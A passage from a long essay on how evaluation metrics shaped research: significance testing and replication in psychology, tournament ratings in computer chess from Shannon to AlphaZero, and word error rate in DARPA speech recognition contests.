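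Editors discouraged replication, the repetition of a study to check its result. Laws cites a survey of 79 editors of social science journals in which 94 per cent said their policies did not encourage it. A natural sciences editor who was asked a similar question answered that replication was rarely an issue "since we publish them". Psychologists may never have used replication as their ordinary check, however. Laws also cites a sample of 500 articles from leading psychology journals since 1900 in which only 1.6 per cent were replications, and most of those changed the original method. Psychologists may once have checked results informally, but they published few replications even before the significance test came into use.

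### The replications of 2015 and after

In the most influential test of this literature, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), some 270 researchers in the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three prominent journals. They used original materials where they could, consulted the original authors, and chose samples large enough to detect effects of the reported size.

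Of the 100 original results, 97 were significant, compared with 36 per cent of the replications. If all the original effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the 97 should have been significant again. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. About half of the cognitive psychology studies replicated, as did about a quarter of the social psychology studies.

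The collaboration itself counted p-values below 0.05, which is an odd way to assess the damage done by that practice, but its other measures gave similar results. The replicating teams judged that they had reproduced 39 per cent of the effects, and the original effect size lay within the replication's confidence interval in 47 per cent of cases.

Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues objected in 2016 that some replications had used different populations or procedures, so a failure to replicate did not necessarily count against the original finding. In a few cases the differences were large. But a later project, *Many Labs 2* (2018), ran each of 28 studies in dozens of laboratories around the world. About half of the effects replicated, and those that failed tended to fail almost everywhere, which is hard to explain by local differences.

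The losses extend beyond psychology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Results replicated for about half of the papers, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

The threshold is not the only cause of this. Böschen (2023), in *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, lists other possible causes, including small and selective samples. Sample size and the threshold are partly connected, though, because when an effect is modest, a small study can reach significance only by overestimating it. A journal that accepts only significant results from small studies will therefore publish inflated estimates, even if every author is honest.

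### The defence of significance testing

Most defenders of significance tests blame the people who use them. *Tests of Statistical Significance Made Sound* (Haig, 2016) observes that most psychologists understand the tests poorly and often use them inappropriately. On this view, the remedy is to teach Fisher's or Neyman and Pearson's reasoning properly. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a weaker defence of judging papers by significance, since editors kept doing so despite decades of criticism and better textbooks.

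Better support for the tests comes from *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, whose editors banned p-values in 2015. Ronald Fricker and colleagues examined the articles it published the following year and found authors claiming more than their data could support. Several would have been more cautious had they run a test. People readily see patterns in noise, and significance tests restrain them somewhat. Judging by plausibility, as psychologists did before 1940, restrains them less when they already believe the result.

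The 2015 replications also suggest that p-values hold useful information. Of the 32 original results with a p-value below 0.001, 20 were significant again, compared with only two of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04. A reader who had considered the size of the p-value, not just whether it was below 0.05, would have predicted the outcome fairly well.

Estes, whose work on averaged curves had shown how group data can mislead, took a moderate position in *Significance Testing in Psychological Research* (1997). He thought that current practice needed improvement but that investigators should be free to choose whether to use a test. By then, investigators who chose not to would have had trouble getting published.

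### Registered reports

Since 2013 a growing number of journals have offered registered reports, which let researchers keep using significance tests but prevent the results from determining publication. Reviewers assess the question and the methods before the researcher collects any data. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they turn out to be.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary articles. The data supported the first tested hypothesis in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary articles, almost the figure Sterling had found six decades earlier.

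Authors choose whether to submit a registered report, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Someone who doubts a hypothesis may prefer a journal that guarantees to publish a negative result, and more than half of the registered reports were replications, often of findings already under suspicion. But even among those that tested new hypotheses, only about half of the results were positive. The gap between that and 96 per cent is too large for the choice of topics to explain easily.

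Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review a set of registered reports and comparable ordinary papers. The reviewers rated the registered reports higher on rigour and overall quality, and about equal on novelty and creativity, which suggests that the format does not reward dull work. Registered reports are still a small part of the literature, and they suit experiments with a definite hypothesis better than open-ended exploration.

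### A journal for single participants

Followers of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner had left the system much earlier. Skinner studied how the consequences of an action affect how often an animal repeats it, typically by recording the behaviour of a single rat or pigeon for many hours. His students found that editors were reluctant to accept studies that had only a few animals and no significance tests. In 1958 they started the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, with Charles Ferster as its first editor, and said it was primarily for experiments on "the behavior of individual organisms".

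These researchers had a different way of ruling out chance. Suppose an observer records how often a child leaves her seat, for several days, until the rate is steady at about 20 times an hour. The teacher then begins to praise her for staying seated, and the rate drops to five. When the teacher stops, it climbs back towards 20, and when the praise resumes, it falls again. The child serves as her own comparison, and each reversal repeats the experiment. The researcher then tries the same procedure with other children. Sidman set out the reasoning in *Tactics of Scientific Research* in 1960. In 1968 the same society launched a second journal for practical applications.

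The method can't be used to study changes that don't reverse, such as learning to read, and testing a few participants can't establish how common an effect is in a population. Group experiments are better for those purposes, and psychologists had good reason to adopt them.

According to *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom*, this separate path spared behaviour analysis, as Skinner's field is now called, from the pervasive replication problem of mainstream psychology. That may be so, but nobody has tested the field's literature in a project like the 2015 one. Selective publication also occurs in the field. Sham and Smith (2014) compared published and unpublished single-participant studies of one autism treatment and found larger effects in the published ones.

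The niche preserved single-case research but isolated the people who did it. David Krantz found in 1971 that Skinner's followers and other psychologists rarely cited each other, so an experimenter elsewhere in the field could complete a doctorate without learning how to run a single-case study. The method also survived outside the journal. Researchers on vision and hearing kept testing a few observers at great length, and neuropsychologists kept describing single patients with brain damage. When the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse drew up standards for single-case research in 2010, it could consult people who had never stopped doing it.

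## Computer chess judged by tournament results

In the 1950s several founders of artificial intelligence took up chess to learn how thinking works. Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, argued in 1958 that a program should make good moves for the right reasons. Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that they valued the work only as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". Within twenty years most chess programmers had given up that aim and were trying to win tournaments.

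They took the metric from chess players, who already had tournaments and numerical ratings. In the Elo system, which the US Chess Federation had adopted by the 1960s, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. The rating depends only on results, so it takes no account of how a player chose the moves or how much computing they took. From 1970 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, held an annual championship for programs. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 to the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

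### Type A and Type B

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways to program the game. He hoped that solving this problem would help researchers solve harder ones, such as translating languages and making logical deductions.

No program can search chess to the end. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰. A program therefore has to stop searching before the end and estimate who is ahead. Shannon suggested a formula, called an evaluation function, that subtracts Black's points from White's. A queen counts as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for such things as badly placed pawns.

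Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −4 | +5 | +6 | −4 |
| C | −1 | +2 | 0 | −1 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so White should choose the move whose lowest score is highest:

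max(+1, −4, −1) = +1.

White plays A rather than B, which could lead to +6 only if Black blunders. This procedure is called minimax, and a deeper search repeats it, taking the minimum at Black's turns and the maximum at White's.

Shannon's Type A program searches every line of play to a fixed depth. He expected it to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side produce about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes to evaluate even at a millionth of a second each. The program might also stop halfway through an exchange of queens and count a queen it was about to lose as still on the board.

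A Type B program searches only promising lines and follows each until the position is quiet. It needs a second formula to decide which moves are worth exploring. Shannon preferred this approach, which is closer to how people play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move, and in one experiment a master considered 44 positions.

Both types of program use minimax, but they differ in which lines they search. Ensmenger often treats minimax as if only Type A programs used it, which makes the victory of full-width search (examining every move, as Type A programs do) look earlier and more complete than it was.

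Programmers soon found a shortcut, alpha–beta pruning, that makes full-width search much faster. In the table, suppose the program has calculated that A is worth +1 and then finds that the first reply to B gives −4. B can't be worth more than −4, so the program skips the other replies. It can drop C after one reply too. It gets the right answer after scoring five positions instead of nine. In the best case, where the program always tries the strongest moves first, a search of three moves by each side scores 2 × 30³ − 1 = 53,999 positions instead of 30⁶ = 729 million. Pruning in a Type B program is riskier because the program discards moves on a guess.

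### Why full-width search won

Full-width search was easy to program. Peter Jennings's Microchess, written in 1976, fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Programmers could change the evaluation function without touching the rest of the program, and a mistake seldom stopped it from working, so amateurs could experiment at home.

It also improved with every faster computer. The number of positions it could search rose linearly with computing power, although Ensmenger says this of its performance as a whole. Search depth grew more slowly, because even with the best possible alpha–beta pruning, searching one more move by each side takes about 30 times as many positions. But computers were getting faster so quickly that programmers could gain rating points without any new idea about chess. This mattered when funders were cutting support for artificial intelligence and few other parts of the field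 could show such steady progress.

Ensmenger credits the turning point to Chess 4.0, a full-width program from Northwestern University that he says won the first ACM championships in the early 1970s. However, older versions of the program won the first three. Slate and Atkin (1988), in *Chess 4.5*, a chapter first published in 1977, list victories in 1970, 1971, 1972, 1973 and 1975, but they only began Chess 4.0, a complete rewrite, in 1973. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, which quotes the chapter at length, shows that the versions up to Chess 3.6 were Type B. ACM's news release *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973) also credits Chess 4.0 with the three earlier titles.

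Selective search won the first three championships, and the programmers who used it abandoned it while they were still unbeaten. They thought their luck would soon run out. Because they prepared for a tournament every year, they had kept patching an old design, and the program had become so disorganised that they had trouble finding its evaluation function. They had also grown dissatisfied with the crude formula that chose which moves to explore. After a suggestion from Peter Frey, a psychologist at Northwestern, they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching, ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

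The new program won five of the seven ACM championships from 1973 to 1979, and others copied it. These results were good evidence against the selective search that programmers could write at the time, but weaker evidence against selective search in general, since a program with a better rule for choosing which moves to search might have done much better.

Tournament results also did not show whether a program won because of better ideas or a faster computer. Marsland and Rushton (1973), in *Mechanisms For Comparing Chess Programs*, questioned the scientific value of tournaments for this reason. Organisers often recorded how long each program took but did not adjust for the power of its computer or for how much other work the computer was doing.

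### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game rematch, having lost to him the year before. Deep Blue had 480 specially designed chips and evaluated 200 million positions a second, about four and a half million times as many as de Groot's master considered altogether.

According to Ensmenger, IBM took Deep Blue apart immediately after its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov and never explained how it worked to other researchers' satisfaction. He suggests that competition and cash prizes may have encouraged the secrecy. Six games against one opponent were too few even to establish a rating. With the machine gone, researchers could not run more games or switch off parts of the program to find out which ones had mattered.

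This was a partial loss of records. Three of the designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, published a detailed technical account in 2002, and museums have kept the cabinets. The code of an older champion survives in full. *Chess 4.6 source code*, which David Slate donated to the Computer History Museum, is the program that won the 1977 world championship.

### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

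In the mid-1960s the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists had studied since about 1910 because it is cheap to keep and breeds in two weeks. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, liked the comparison but thought chess programmers had failed to live up to it. A month after Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy wrote in *AI as Sport* (1997) that they had behaved like geneticists who devoted themselves to "breeding racing Drosophila", which would have taught them something but mainly produced very fast flies.

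McCarthy named three human ways of thinking that chess programs did without. People ignore most legal moves, as early programs also did. People also reason by analogy. Similarly, when an early Soviet program found that a move was bad, it rejected the same move in parallel positions unless something relevant had changed. Later programs rejected the same moves millions of times. Finally, people divide the board into regions, consider each somewhat separately and then think about how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He argued that people would play almost as well as before, but a program that searched every legal move could no longer search deeply.

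McCarthy complained about both the loss of existing methods and the failure to invent a new one. Chess programmers abandoned pruning and analogy, but nobody had a good way to program a computer to divide the board into parts.

An endgame puzzle shows what McCarthy thought was missing from computer chess. White wins by walking his king around a wall of pawns and capturing one of them, which takes up to ten moves. In 1974 the chess programmer Hans Berliner used the puzzle to argue that a program needed a global plan, since one searching five moves deep (counting both sides' moves) would play the wrong move. In 1989 McCarthy asked contestants at the world computer championship to try it. *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) reports that every program that attempted it found the solution by brute force in 3 to 20 seconds. The programs stored the scores of positions they had already examined,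 and the same positions kept recurring because only the kings and one pawn could move.

A person solves the puzzle by noticing the route around the pawns and the few squares where Black's king must stay to stop White's free pawn. If White's king started further away, a person could find the plan just as easily, but a program would have to search deeper. McCarthy was right that people and programs solve the puzzle differently. But the puzzle was meant to show that programs needed a plan, and they solved it without one.

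McCarthy had been proposing other tests for years. In a letter to Monroe Newborn, an organiser of the ACM tournaments, McCarthy (1979) asked for entry requirements that would raise the tournaments' scientific level. *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989) proposed new forms of competition and suggested a standard set of positions on which researchers could compare how much lookahead different algorithms needed. After Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy called for tournaments with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second per move on identical machines.

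These tests would have removed the advantage of faster hardware. But they would have rewarded efficient search, and a program can search efficiently without thinking like a person. Researchers with the original aim would still have needed to compare the program's reasoning with a person's.

Computer chess research faced obstacles besides tournaments. In the 1970s McCarthy explained to a manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, how a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to recognizing complex patterns in general. The manager accepted the point but asked the student not to acknowledge the agency's support.

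### What chess gave to other work

*The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) records a panel of chess programmers debating the benefits and drawbacks of judging programs by tournament results. Jonathan Schaeffer complained that most of the work was engineering, not science. Programmers had a reason to make a routine 10 per cent faster but little reason to spend years on a program that could learn. He also expected conventional methods to be inadequate to beat the world champion for a long time, but Deep Blue did so six years later.

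Even Schaeffer thought that some of the search methods were useful elsewhere, such as iterative deepening. A program using this method searches one move deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out. It uses each result to decide which moves to try first in the next search, which makes alpha–beta pruning more effective. David Wilkins, another panellist, considered chess productive for a field with so little funding, partly because researchers could tell whether a new program was better than the last, which they often could not do in fields such as language understanding. Regan adds massively parallel computing to the areas that gained in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

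Tony Marsland, who had questioned tournaments in 1973, now recommended that other parts of artificial intelligence use direct competition. Many of them later adopted benchmarks. But he also found it remarkable that nobody had significantly improved the Soviet method of analogies in 15 years.

Some of the human knowledge that programmers left out had not helped. Hsu, then working on Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, reported that strong players had revised its evaluation function several times without much improvement and had sometimes made it worse. He preferred to ask experts which features mattered and to calculate the values of those features statistically from recorded games. Much of the experts' skill was tacit, and they could not turn it into reliable numbers.

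Robert Levinson wanted to build a chess program with almost no help from experts. His program Morph learned the value of piece patterns from its own games and looked only one move ahead. Shannon had considered a program that adjusted its evaluation function based on its results, but knew of no practical way to do it. Levinson remarked that full-width search had been so successful that hardly anyone had tried anything else.

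Psychologists continued to study how people play chess, an aim from the 1950s that most chess programmers had dropped. Simon and William Chase (1973) described a theory of how experts find checkmating combinations.

### AlphaZero and current engines

Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that computer chess had had no "second act". Six years later DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence company, announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network estimates the result and assigns a probability to each legal move. These outputs serve the same purposes as Shannon's two formulas, one for scoring positions and one for choosing which moves to explore. The program spends most of its search on the moves that look best.

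In results DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched about 60 million. With a good enough way to choose among moves, selective search could beat a program that examined a thousand times as many positions.

AlphaZero does not prove McCarthy's claim that champions could play with far less computation. Evaluating a position with its network takes much more arithmetic than adding up the pieces, so it ran on special chips. DeepMind also used thousands of these chips to generate the games AlphaZero learned from. Nobody could have built it in 1973. Tournaments may have discouraged earlier work on learning, but they can't account for most of the delay.

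Selective search had also begun to return well before AlphaZero. By the late 1980s some programmers were using the null-move method, in which the program lets the opponent move twice in a row and, if its own position is still very good, abandons that line without a full search. McCarthy noted that Deep Blue did some of this riskier kind of pruning deep in its search. By the time Stockfish played AlphaZero, it too pruned heavily and hardly fitted Shannon's description of Type A.

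AlphaZero's search method came from programs for the board game Go. Go programmers also judged their programs by who won, but they had to keep working on selective search because a player can have as many as 361 legal moves, which made full-width search hopeless. Chess programmers had abandoned selective search under the same kind of metric because full-width search was the better way to win at chess with the computers of the time.

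The strongest engines now combine the two traditions. Stockfish runs a very fast alpha–beta search with heavy pruning. Since 2020 it has scored positions with a small neural network designed so that the program can update it quickly after each move. In 2023 its developers removed the last of the handwritten evaluation function. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, follows AlphaZero's design more closely.

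None of these programs is a model of human thought. In one second, AlphaZero searched over a thousand times as many positions as de Groot's master considered in choosing a move. Maia, a research program released in 2020, comes nearer to the original aim. Its developers trained it on games between people of different ratings to predict the move a player at a given level will make, including mistakes. It is right about half the time, but it doesn't explain how people choose their moves, which is what Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to know.

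## Speech recognition and machine translation judged by automatic error scores

In the mid-1980s, the defence agency DARPA offered speech recognition researchers money again after a long shortage, on condition that they compete to make the fewest errors transcribing the same recordings. Machine translation researchers adopted an automatic score in 2002. Programs in both fields improved greatly under these scores, and statistical methods that learned from data replaced methods based on linguistics.

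### Pierce and the loss of funding

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, reported that machine translation was poor and did not justify its cost. John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, chaired the committee. The blog Earning My Turns (2008) repeats the common view that the report ended nearly all US government support for machine translation for more than two decades.

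The committee had not recommended this. Kenneth Church points out in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that the committee wanted the government to fund two kinds of work. Peer reviewers would judge long-term research on language by its scientific merit, while practical work to help translators would have to show that it made translation faster, cheaper and better. In Koch and Peterson's terms, the committee wanted organic evaluation for the science and formal evaluation for the applications.

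Pierce criticised speech recognition research in a two-page letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in 1969. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline", and wrote that its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He also complained that nobody could interpret their results, because a recogniser might get 95 per cent of words right in one set of conditions and do far worse in another. He called programs that matched patterns of sound an artful deception, and thought such deception was likely to succeed sooner than science would.

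Church thinks few of the replies were as good as the letter, but adds that the contest was unfair because some of Pierce's opponents were junior academics about to be denied tenure. According to Koch and Peterson, American funders largely lost interest in computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one DARPA programme in the early 1970s. Some companies continued with their own money, including IBM, where Frederick Jelinek's group spent these years developing statistical methods for speech.

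### The Common Task Framework

Koch and Peterson credit the revival to Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, who proposed scored competitions in 1985. Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, organised the first ones. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, credit Wayne with the whole scheme, known as the Common Task Framework. The funder defines a narrow task, all competitors get the same data to develop their programs, and a neutral referee scores the programs on unseen data. Competitors then have to explain their methods to one another. The combination of a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule is now called a benchmark, and researchers later adopted benchmarks throughout artificial intelligence.

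Pierce had complained that researchers attracted money through glamour and deceit, and Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, calls the emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof". He thinks DARPA could not have funded any other sort of programme at the time. The competitions made results comparable, but Pierce had also objected in his letter to pattern matching, which the competitions soon encouraged.

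In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, Wayne described DARPA's aim as technology that the Department of Defense could use in many applications. One researcher complained that the tests were like being in first grade again. Even so, Orr and Kang report that some laboratories joined without DARPA funding, and that researchers began testing their own programs every hour.

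David Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes how the National Bureau of Standards, as referee, settled the test rules with DARPA and the competing laboratories. They had planned to use 1,200 test sentences for each type of recogniser, but agreed on 100 because processing took so long. The standard scoring software, which came later that year, combined features from programs that several of the laboratories had written. The researchers therefore had some control over the metric, but DARPA chose the goal and controlled the funding.

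### Word error rate

The score is the word error rate. The software lines up a program's output with a correct transcript and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (*S*), where the program gives the wrong word; deletions (*D*), where it misses a word; and insertions (*I*), where it adds one. If the correct transcript has *N* words,

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Suppose a speaker says "show the ships that are in the gulf" and the program produces "show ships that were in the old gulf".

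| Speaker | show | the | ships | that | are | in | the | – | gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | show | – | ships | that | were | in | the | old | gulf |
| Error | | *D* | | | *S* | | | *I* | |

The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 37.5 per cent. It can exceed 100 per cent, because a program can insert any number of words. A program that produced twelve wrong words for this eight-word sentence would make eight substitutions and four insertions, and score 150 per cent.

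Every error counts the same, so missing "the" counts as much as missing "not". Pallett notes in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that missing "the" typically accounted for a large proportion of the best programs' errors, and that most of these omissions left the meaning intact. A laboratory could report them separately, but they still counted towards the main score, as did writing "max" when the speaker had said "maximum".

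In 1988 Melvyn Hunt found a subtler fault in the scoring software. The software chooses the alignment with the fewest penalties, so when a transcript is mostly wrong it counts accidental matches as correct and misclassifies some errors. Hunt simulated a very poor recogniser that deleted 26.9 per cent of the words and inserted as many words as the speaker had said. The software put deletions at 0.16 per cent and insertions at 73.2 per cent. For a good recogniser its estimates were almost exact. A new method that started badly would therefore have looked rather better than it was, contrary to what one would expect from a metric that people accuse of suppressing new methods.

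### The contests of 1987 and 1988

The first task was to transcribe sentences about managing naval resources, drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon University entered ANGEL, a program based on rules for identifying speech sounds. BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, entered a hidden Markov model.

A hidden Markov model represents each speech sound as a short chain of states. Each state has a probability of producing any given slice of sound, and a probability of giving way to the next state. Programmers estimate these numbers from recordings. If *X* is the recording and *M* is the model for some sequence of words, the program looks for the *M* that maximises

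*p*(*X* | *M*) × *P*(*M*).

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely anyone is to say them. In *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, Bourlard and Morgan acknowledge that the method treats speech as constant within each state and then jumping to the next, which is clearly wrong. But it lets researchers calculate everything from data.

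According to Koch and Peterson, BBN won narrowly in 1987, and the hidden Markov model won decisively the next year, when five more teams took part. John Makhoul of BBN told Koch and Peterson that linguists had previously derided such models as "dumb engineering". So within two years of the first test, scoring by the metric had established a method that informal judgement had held back.

The 1987 result was less clear than this account suggests. Pallett records that in March BBN's program transcribed 100 sentences from four speakers whose voices it had been trained on, with 600 training sentences intended for each speaker. Carnegie Mellon's results came about a month later, for 100 different sentences from ten speakers its program had not been trained on, which is a harder task. Each laboratory could also use its own scoring software. The narrow margin is therefore weak evidence that BBN had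 the better method. In June 1988 the Bureau tested both types of recogniser on the same 300 sentences so that people could compare them.

By then Carnegie Mellon had a hidden Markov model too. Its program, SPHINX, could recognise speech from people whose voices were not in its training data. In *The SPHINX speech recognition system*, Lee, Hon and colleagues (1989) reported a word accuracy of 96 per cent with a grammar that limited which words could follow each other, and 82 per cent without one. The designers still used phonetics, adding knowledge about how long words last and how neighbouring sounds alter one another, as *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* explains.

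*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* reports that researchers cut the word error rate by more than a factor of five in a decade, and that by then a program could transcribe speech from new speakers in real time on an ordinary workstation.

Competitors could also raise their scores without improving their recognisers. Pallett warned in 1987 that repeated use of the same test sentences amounted to training on them, and reported that some grammars had been adapted to a set of sentences that included the test sentences. The problem persists, and Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* describes adding private test recordings to a public ranking of speech recognisers.

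The early tests covered a small part of human speech. Of the ten unfamiliar speakers in the March 1987 test, at least nine had degrees and seven were men. They read prepared sentences into a noise-cancelling headset. Some researchers were already working on changes of dialect, microphone and speaking style, but the test could not measure their progress. A committee later designed a replacement that covered such work, and DARPA's managers generally set harder tasks once error rates had fallen. Tests took longer to include people with speech disorders. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025), at the University of Illinois, reported on its first competition to transcribe their speech, and one competitor said that voice technology had previously been inaccessible to patients. The project still used word error rate, which was adequate here. The field had neglected these speakers by leaving them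 out of its data.

### The argument for increasing the error rate

By the mid-1990s some speech researchers thought the competitions had begun to hold the field back. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that years of tuning had brought the leading programs to a local optimum, where no small change would improve them but a quite different method might. Almost any sufficiently new idea would then raise the error rate at first, and researchers who pursued only reductions would suppress it. Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan developed the argument in a longer paper of the same title in 1996.

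Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, restate it with a formula. Let *P* stand for all the settings of a recogniser, and let

error = *F*(*P*).

If *F* is shaped like a single valley, a researcher can reach the bottom by accepting every small change that reduces the error and rejecting the rest. If there are several valleys, the same rule stops at the bottom of the nearest one. To reach a deeper valley, the researcher must first accept changes that increase the error.

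Speech recognisers probably had many possible designs that any small change would make worse, because their components depended on one another. Hermansky and Morgan describe recognisers as collections of often mutually interfering modules, each of which had reduced the error when someone added it. A new component may do badly simply because engineers have adjusted the others to suit the old one, and they can't tell whether this is the reason until they have readjusted the rest.

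Bourlard cited cases in which researchers made recognition worse before improving it, including one with an initial error rate of 130 per cent. Hermansky and Morgan add that speech researchers almost never published such intermediate results. As reviewers and editors, they had rarely received a paper that reported only a failure, so they suspected that authors were censoring themselves, as psychologists did with non-significant results. They wanted journals to judge a paper by the importance of its question and the skill of the experiment. Psychologists later adopted much the same idea in registered reports.

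Other speech researchers published replies to the 1996 paper, including Jelinek, who had done as much as anyone to establish statistical recognition. Hermansky and Morgan cite his reply when they suggest that many of the issues Pierce raised were valid.

The problem with the argument is that bad ideas also raise the error rate, and they far outnumber good ones. A funder who accepted it without some other test of promise would have no reason to refuse anyone. Hermansky and Morgan also admit that the 1996 paper concentrated largely on approaches its authors were proposing at the time. But there are other tests. A new method might match the old one with a much simpler program, or cope better with noise. The best candidate in the 1990s arguably had both advantages.

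### Neural networks in speech

This candidate was the hybrid recogniser, which Bourlard and Morgan had helped to develop. It kept the hidden Markov model to handle the order and timing of sounds, but used a neural network to score how well each slice of the recording, about a hundredth of a second long, fitted each of the model's states.

The two parts don't fit together directly. Given a slice *x*, the network estimates *P*(*q* | *x*), the probability that the speaker is in state *q*. The hidden Markov model needs *p*(*x* | *q*), the probability that state *q* would produce that slice. Bayes' rule connects them:

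*P*(*q* | *x*) / *P*(*q*) = *p*(*x* | *q*) / *p*(*x*).

*p*(*x*) is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which one fits best, and the program only has to divide the network's output for each state by how common that state is. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.30 to the sound "s" and 0.05 to "zh", the sound in the middle of "measure". If 6 per cent of all slices are "s" and 0.5 per cent are "zh", the results are 0.30 / 0.06 = 5 and 0.05 / 0.005 = 10. The slice is better evidence for "zh" than for "s", and the rest of the program can then check whether a word containing "zh" makes sense there.

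Bourlard and Morgan report that in several controlled tests, hybrids with simple models of each sound were at least as accurate as more common hidden Markov models and seemed to need less computing and memory to run. They also describe a version that analysed separate frequency bands and was more robust to noise. *Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems* reports that adding neural networks to a leading recogniser at the research institute SRI improved its accuracy and made its model less complex.

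Neural networks' error scores were good enough to publish, but not good enough for most laboratories to abandon programs they had tuned for years. Conventional recognisers were also easier to train on large collections of speech, because engineers could divide the work among many computers.

A few groups kept working on the method, including Morgan's at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and Bourlard's at IDIAP in Switzerland, and Tony Robinson led similar work at Cambridge. From 2000, Hermansky and others fed the outputs of a neural network into an otherwise ordinary recogniser, so some mainstream programs contained a network even when few people were trying to build a recogniser around one. In Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton's group studied networks with many layers, with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

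Two of Hinton's students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, applied these deeper networks to speech in 2009. Microsoft took up the work, and in 2011 its researchers Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu reported a word error rate of 18.5 per cent on recorded telephone conversations, compared with 27.4 per cent for a well-tuned conventional recogniser. The next year researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported similar gains.

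Microsoft's program was still a hybrid that combined the network with the hidden Markov model, much as Bourlard and Morgan had. But its network had many layers between input and output, while earlier networks had usually had one. The network's outputs stood for thousands of finely divided states. The researchers trained it on hundreds of hours of speech, using graphics processors that did the arithmetic far faster than the computers of the 1990s.

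A quite different method made a third fewer errors, which supports the claim that conventional recognisers were at a local optimum. The result gives less support to the claim that reliance on the error rate had suppressed neural networks, because more tolerant reviewers in 1996 could not have supplied the processors they needed. The error rate also helped neural networks gain acceptance, since the reduction on a standard test convinced the other laboratories of their merits.

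### Linguistics that students no longer learned

From about 1988, researchers working on written language began adopting the statistical methods of speech recognition. Their basic tool was the n-gram, a sequence of *n* words. A program counts these sequences in a large body of text and uses the counts to predict each word from the one or two before it. Noam Chomsky had shown in the 1950s that this approach misses grammatical links between distant words. In "The man who said that the ships were late is arriving today", the verb "is" agrees with "man", eight words earlier, and counts of three-word sequences cannot connect them.

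Jelinek is remembered for saying that "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". Church, who helped lead the return to statistics, defends it. Text had become available in unprecedented quantities, funding was scarce, and doing something simple seemed better than doing nothing. Programs that tried to handle distant connections between words tended to fix a few rare cases and break more common ones.

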